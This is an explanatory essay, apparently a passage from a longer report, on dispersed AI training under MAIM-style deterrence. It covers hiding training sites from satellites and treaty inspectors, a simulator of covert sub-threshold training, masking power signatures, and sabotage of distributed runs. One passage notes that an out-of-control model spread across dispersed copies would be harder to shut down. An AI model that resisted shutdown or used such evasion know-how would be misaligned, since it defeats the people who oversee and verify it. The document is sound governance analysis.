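The machines need new weights now and then, but they can keep working from a version a few steps out of date while the new one arrives. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts used to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. These machines used four times as much compute as the ones that adjusted the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, although they say the cause is unclear.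 Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

Inference is even easier to spread across sites. A site that holds the weights can answer a question without help from other sites, which is how companies already serve customers around the world. Machines too small to hold a whole model can share one, though every answer then has to pass through several of them. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) ran a test network with the dimensions of a 76-billion-parameter model on three machines over public connections. The test covered only the mechanics of running a network this way, and the network was not a useful model.

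Much recent progress has come from these later phases, so a growing share of AI work can run in many places. Epoch AI expects a real 10-gigawatt cluster to use most of its compute for reinforcement learning and generating training data, and it treated pure pretraining as the hardest test of its plan.

### Why developers still build very large single sites

Epoch AI gives several reasons why developers don't spread out as much as they could. Long links add points of failure, and engineers have to write more complicated software to schedule the work and save checkpoints. Each location needs its own permits, and fiber between states needs additional ones. A single site is also more flexible, because a method that works over long links also works inside one building, but the reverse may not be true. If the next advance in AI needs more traffic between chips, a company with scattered sites might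 be unable to use it.

Electricity supply, however, is a reason to use several smaller sites. In the United States, a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build lines and power plants for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Smaller sites can use existing capacity. One study that Epoch AI cites found that 76 gigawatts would be available if data centers cut back their power use for about 22 hours a year.

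So far, companies have mostly tried to get as much power as they can in one place. Crusoe, a data center developer, says a 1.8-gigawatt campus it is building in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to turn to several linked sites mainly above that scale, with each site drawing between hundreds of megawatts and a few gigawatts. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's plan, at 300 megawatts, would need about a quarter as much power as the computing hardware now at Colossus 2.

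## Whether dispersed training defeats a campaign of strikes

Satellites could easily find the 23 linked sites in Epoch AI's plan. A developer could instead spread a training run over sites too small for anyone to notice. In May 2026 Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, published a simulator that estimates how well this would work. He built it to study whether a company could evade an international agreement on AI, so it models a developer hiding from a regulator and does not include attacks.

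### Training below the reporting limit

The rules in the simulator come from an agreement that Aaron Scher and other researchers proposed in 2025. It would ban pretraining above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Rahman's developer therefore builds nodes (self-contained groups of chips) no more powerful than that and connects them over ordinary 100-megabit-per-second broadband. The regulator searches for them with satellite images, power and water records, internet traffic data and inspections.

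The developer has about two years. Rahman takes this limit from an Epoch AI formula for the longest run worth attempting, since a run that goes on too long loses to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. He guesses that under the agreement hardware would improve by a factor of 1.06 a year, software by 1.5 and spending by 1.03:

1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years

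At today's growth rates the same formula gives about four and a half months.

The simulator then works out how much of the computing goes to waste. It multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor with four parts:

η = η<sub>H</sub> × η<sub>comp</sub> × η<sub>rep</sub> × η<sub>act</sub>

The first part, η<sub>H</sub>, accounts for the 2 to 10 percent lost by exchanging updates rarely. Compressing the updates (η<sub>comp</sub>) loses another 1 percent. Drift between the copies of the model (η<sub>rep</sub>) usually causes the largest loss and can leave as little as 15 percent of the compute useful. The last part, η<sub>act</sub>, applies only when a model is too big for one node and must be split across several.

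A second penalty, χ, accounts for the model's small size. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters. A small model trained with an enormous amount of compute learns less than a larger model would from the same amount. Rahman calls the compute that remains after this penalty "quality-adjusted compute."

| Target | Nodes | Hardware cost | Compute after efficiency losses (FLOP) | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
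|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
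| GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The three round numbers are legal or proposed thresholds. The agreement would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup>, and California's 2025 law covers developers above 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer could secretly exceed the agreement's limit for less than the price of many houses.

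Getting near the frontier this way is much harder. Between the 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> rows, the cost rises more than 120-fold, but quality-adjusted compute only about triples. The last row is equivalent to a well-proportioned run of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is about what GPT-4 (2023) took and roughly 1/24 of what Grok 4 (2025) took. Better training methods would make the hidden model stronger than GPT-4, but the leading developers have those methods too.

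The last row uses 75,296 H100s, about 5 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If they were all in one building and ran at 40 percent of their peak speed of 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, they would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under three weeks:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days

The larger figures are uncertain. Rahman fitted his efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the simulator extrapolates them to as many as 250 times more copies. He also assumes the developer can find tens of trillions of tokens of good text. On the other hand, he thinks the quality adjustment penalizes mildly overtrained models too much, which developers like because small models are cheap to run.

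### A state that expects an attack

A government that fears sabotage by a rival doesn't have to hide from its own regulator, so it can lay its own fiber and put thousands of chips at each site. Rahman notes that costs rise much more slowly with bigger nodes. But a government racing its rival can't spend two years on one model.

A developer could protect a dispersed project in three ways: hide the sites, build more of them than an attacker is willing to strike, or design the training run to continue when some are lost. Small sites are easier to hide, but a model trains more efficiently on a few large ones.

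### Hiding the sites

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size takes up only about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers, which small buildings rarely have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source program for classifying satellite images, which found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies can presumably detect smaller ones.

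Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state hides its chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million untraced.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already described a way to stay below the limit of satellite detection. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart suggest a government could easily afford this even if it made training 30 percent more expensive.

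Such a network would achieve far more than Rahman's developer does. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (7.9 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

The run would take about 130 days after allowing for drift between 20 copies of the model, based on Epoch AI's interpretation of the scaling experiments. The training compute of frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so the resulting model would probably be well behind the best models of late 2026, though still capable.

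*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers where a state might conceal 100,000 H100s. Data centers on the seabed are feasible, but large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, which are extremely hard to do underwater. Repairs are easier in a mine, and an ordinary industrial building is easier still to conceal, because extra trucks and workers there attract little notice.

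### Finding them anyway

Since hidden buildings are hard to spot, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the few plants that make them. Dispersed training wastes compute, so it needs more chips and is more exposed to this tracking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using records from the makers of other specialized equipment to find undeclared data centers, and checking building designs for secret rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

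Future chips could also be designed so that their location can be checked. Servers at known places would send a chip signals, and its response time would limit how far away it could be. Most chips already in use can't do this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, chip production may be less concentrated than it is now.

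These methods would serve the United States better than China. Washington could require location checks on the American-designed chips it allows to be exported, but Beijing has no similar control over chips in American data centers. Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chances treats China as the saboteur, and China would have to rely mostly on satellites, hackers and spies.

A hidden network needs staff to install and repair machines at every site, which would give spies many people to approach. Rahman points out that any of these workers could talk. He rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, because a program run by one government cannot easily reach insiders in another country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests watching for unusual hiring and chip rentals, and running sting operations in which agents pretend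 to recruit for a secret project.

Internet traffic is little help in finding dispersed training sites. In Rahman's simulator, a training run spread across small nodes can reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second per node, which is below the average upload speed of an American connection. Encryption also hides the content of the traffic.

A power meter can reveal more, but only at a site that somebody has already found. In each step of training, the chips work hard and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as its speed changes. On simulated data, the program recognized at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings and mistook inference for training 1 percent of the time. An operator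 could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective method hid up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the program still caught 87 percent of the runs. In small tests, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same quality.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and a state that expected an attack would be unlikely to let its rival install a meter. The method suits a treaty with inspectors. Each site in a dispersed run would probably still show the rhythm of training, because it trains its own copy of the model step by step.

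### Building too many to attack

A government could leave its data centers in full view and rely on having too many to destroy easily. The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in about 450 silos spread over five states. The silos' locations are public, but an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them all.

Training one model across two dozen giant data centers is realistic, but nobody will build 450 of them for that purpose. Epoch AI's plan uses about two dozen, and linking the sites adds very little to the cost.

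An attacker with good missiles could probably hit 23 known sites, but would find it harder to keep the conflict small. The MAIM escalation ladder puts a strike on one data center on the fourth rung, and attacks on many data centers on the fifth, alongside broader hostilities. If a state spreads a training run over two dozen sites, its rival can bomb one or two and accomplish little, or bomb most of them and risk a general war. In a conflict with a nuclear power, that risk may protect the project better than hardening the sites with concrete would.

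The sites may share weak points, however. Several might depend on the same gas pipeline, or on a few places where long-distance fiber routes meet. Cutting a cable would probably stop a run that exchanges data at every step, but only until crews repaired the cable.

### Losing some sites and carrying on

In DiLoCo-style training, each site has its own nearly current copy of the model. An attacker who destroys one site therefore destroys its chips but erases only the training that the site had not yet shared with the others.

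Suppose 23 equal sites would finish a run in 100 days, as in Epoch AI's plan, and an attack on the first day destroys three of them. If the other 20 continue, the run takes 15 days longer:

100 × 23 ÷ 20 = 115 days

To delay the run by six months, the attacker would have to destroy 15 sites on the first day, or 18 if half of the run were already done. Both figures assume that no replacement chips arrive to shorten the delay and that the software keeps working after losing so many sites at once.

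Google's failure tests give some reason to think dispersed training might defeat a campaign of strikes. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, learners that rejoined with an out-of-date copy of the model did not noticeably harm the result, so a site could probably rejoin after a blackout. But those failures hit individual chips at random moments, whereas an attacker would hit whole sites at the same time.

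Dispersal protects much less against covert sabotage than against strikes. All the sites run the same software and average one another's updates, so a fault that an intruder introduces at one site can reach the rest at the next exchange. More sites also mean more staff to bribe and more buildings to break into. Hendrycks and colleagues list the software that handles faulty chips as a possible target, and a dispersed run depends on that software more than most runs do. A validator program like Covenant-72B's would catch crude tampering, though perhaps not a very small bias.

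### Whether large data centers will stop mattering

Kryś and colleagues argue that the new training methods erode governments' ability to detect a dangerous run and shut it down in an emergency. In a decentralized network with no coordinator, governments might have no one to order to stop. A state's own dispersed project would have a coordinator, so the state could still halt it, but a rival could not. If the model got out of control, the copies that protected the project from bombs would also make the model harder for the state to turn off.

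Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better chips, better algorithms and dispersed training will let developers go beyond today's frontier without big data centers. They conclude that deterrence like MAIM could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. Ansari thinks governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if dispersed training keeps scaling.

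Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing the amount they need. They therefore expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

These views are compatible, because a model as good as today's best will get cheaper to train while the best model of the day stays expensive. The implications for MAIM depend on whether states fear a particular level of ability or fear falling behind. If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level, small hidden sites will eventually be enough to reach it, and bombing large data centers will only delay that. If the danger is that one country gets far ahead, large sites will matter for as long as compute does. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about both dangers.

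The intelligence recursion they most want to deter would be unusually easy to spread across many sites. If an AI researcher were the size of the one-terabyte model from the earlier example, each copy would fit on one of Rahman's small nodes. The copies would not need fast links to each other, but they would need larger clusters to test their ideas on big models.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that large pretraining runs may be fairly easy to sabotage, but that other countries may get no warning if an existing model needs only a little further training to become dangerous.

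### Nuclear programs that spread out or dug in

Iraq's secret weapons program after 1981 was spread over many sites. When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its planners had listed two nuclear targets, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*. UN inspectors later found more than twenty sites. The bombing had missed much of the program. Iraq had to admit the inspectors under the ceasefire, and they dismantled the program.

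Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom to protect it from attack. Western governments exposed the plant in 2009, before it was running. Israel had no bomb that could reach the centrifuges, which left the United States as the only possible attacker. In June 2025 the United States dropped a dozen of its heaviest bombs on the plant.

An enrichment plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year uses far less electricity than a site with 5,000 AI chips, which makes it easier to hide. But the uranium has to travel between sites in trucks, which can be followed or bombed, whereas AI sites exchange only data.

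### Whether threats would push developers apart

The threat of strikes would give AI developers another reason, besides scarce electricity, to use several sites. The UAE's reported plan to break up its giant campus after Iran's drone attacks shows how a government may respond when its sites look vulnerable. But that campus was meant to serve customers as well as train models, and serving customers is easier to spread across sites than a single training run.

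Hiding a training run is a much bigger step than dispersing it. An American company with investors, permits and paying users would find it difficult, so it would probably take a secret government project. China's government could order one more easily, but China has fewer chips, so the waste would hurt it more.

Dispersal creates a problem for MAIM, which works best on projects that stay large and visible. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest mutual observation in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft get sharper images than satellites but can still photograph only the outside of a building. Dispersal would also be hard to interpret, since a company that builds ten medium-sized data centers may just be short of power.

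A rival that lost track of the main project might attack the wrong place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that fires missiles at a data center because it mistakenly believes the most advanced model is training there, perhaps after the other side has begun to hide its work. The strike would risk nuclear escalation, and the real project would continue elsewhere.
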